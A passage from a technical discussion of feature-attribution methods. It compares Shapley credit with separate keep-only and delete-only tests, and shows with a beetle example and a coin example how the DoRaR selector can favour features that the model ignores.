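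Reporting the two sides separately is more informative than reporting only their average. The Shapley credit of 0.2 for x2 is the average of 0.4, the gain from keeping only x2, and 0, the loss from deleting only x2. If deleting a single feature changes the output while the kept features stay the same, the model must respond to that feature, whatever the fill. An unchanged output does not show that the model ignores the feature, because the generator may have restored it.

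Separate tests can also help when the features are independent and the choice of fill hardly matters. Kumar and colleagues describe a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature as the cause because it is necessary, but the Shapley value divides the credit among all three features. If the beetle has both mutations, deleting one feature at a time would identify only the temperature.

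DoRaR combines the two sides, and its selector is trained against the second generator, which creates the same incentive as conditional fill. Suppose we add a third coin that is unrelated to the others and that the model also ignores, and let DoRaR select two of the three. Selecting x1 with either of the other coins preserves the output perfectly. But the second generator can reduce its prediction loss to 0.33 if x2 is left over, compared with 0.69 if the third coin is. Training therefore favours selecting x2 over the third coin, although the model uses neither. Replacing the second generator with a marginal fill would remove this preference but bring back off-distribution inputs.
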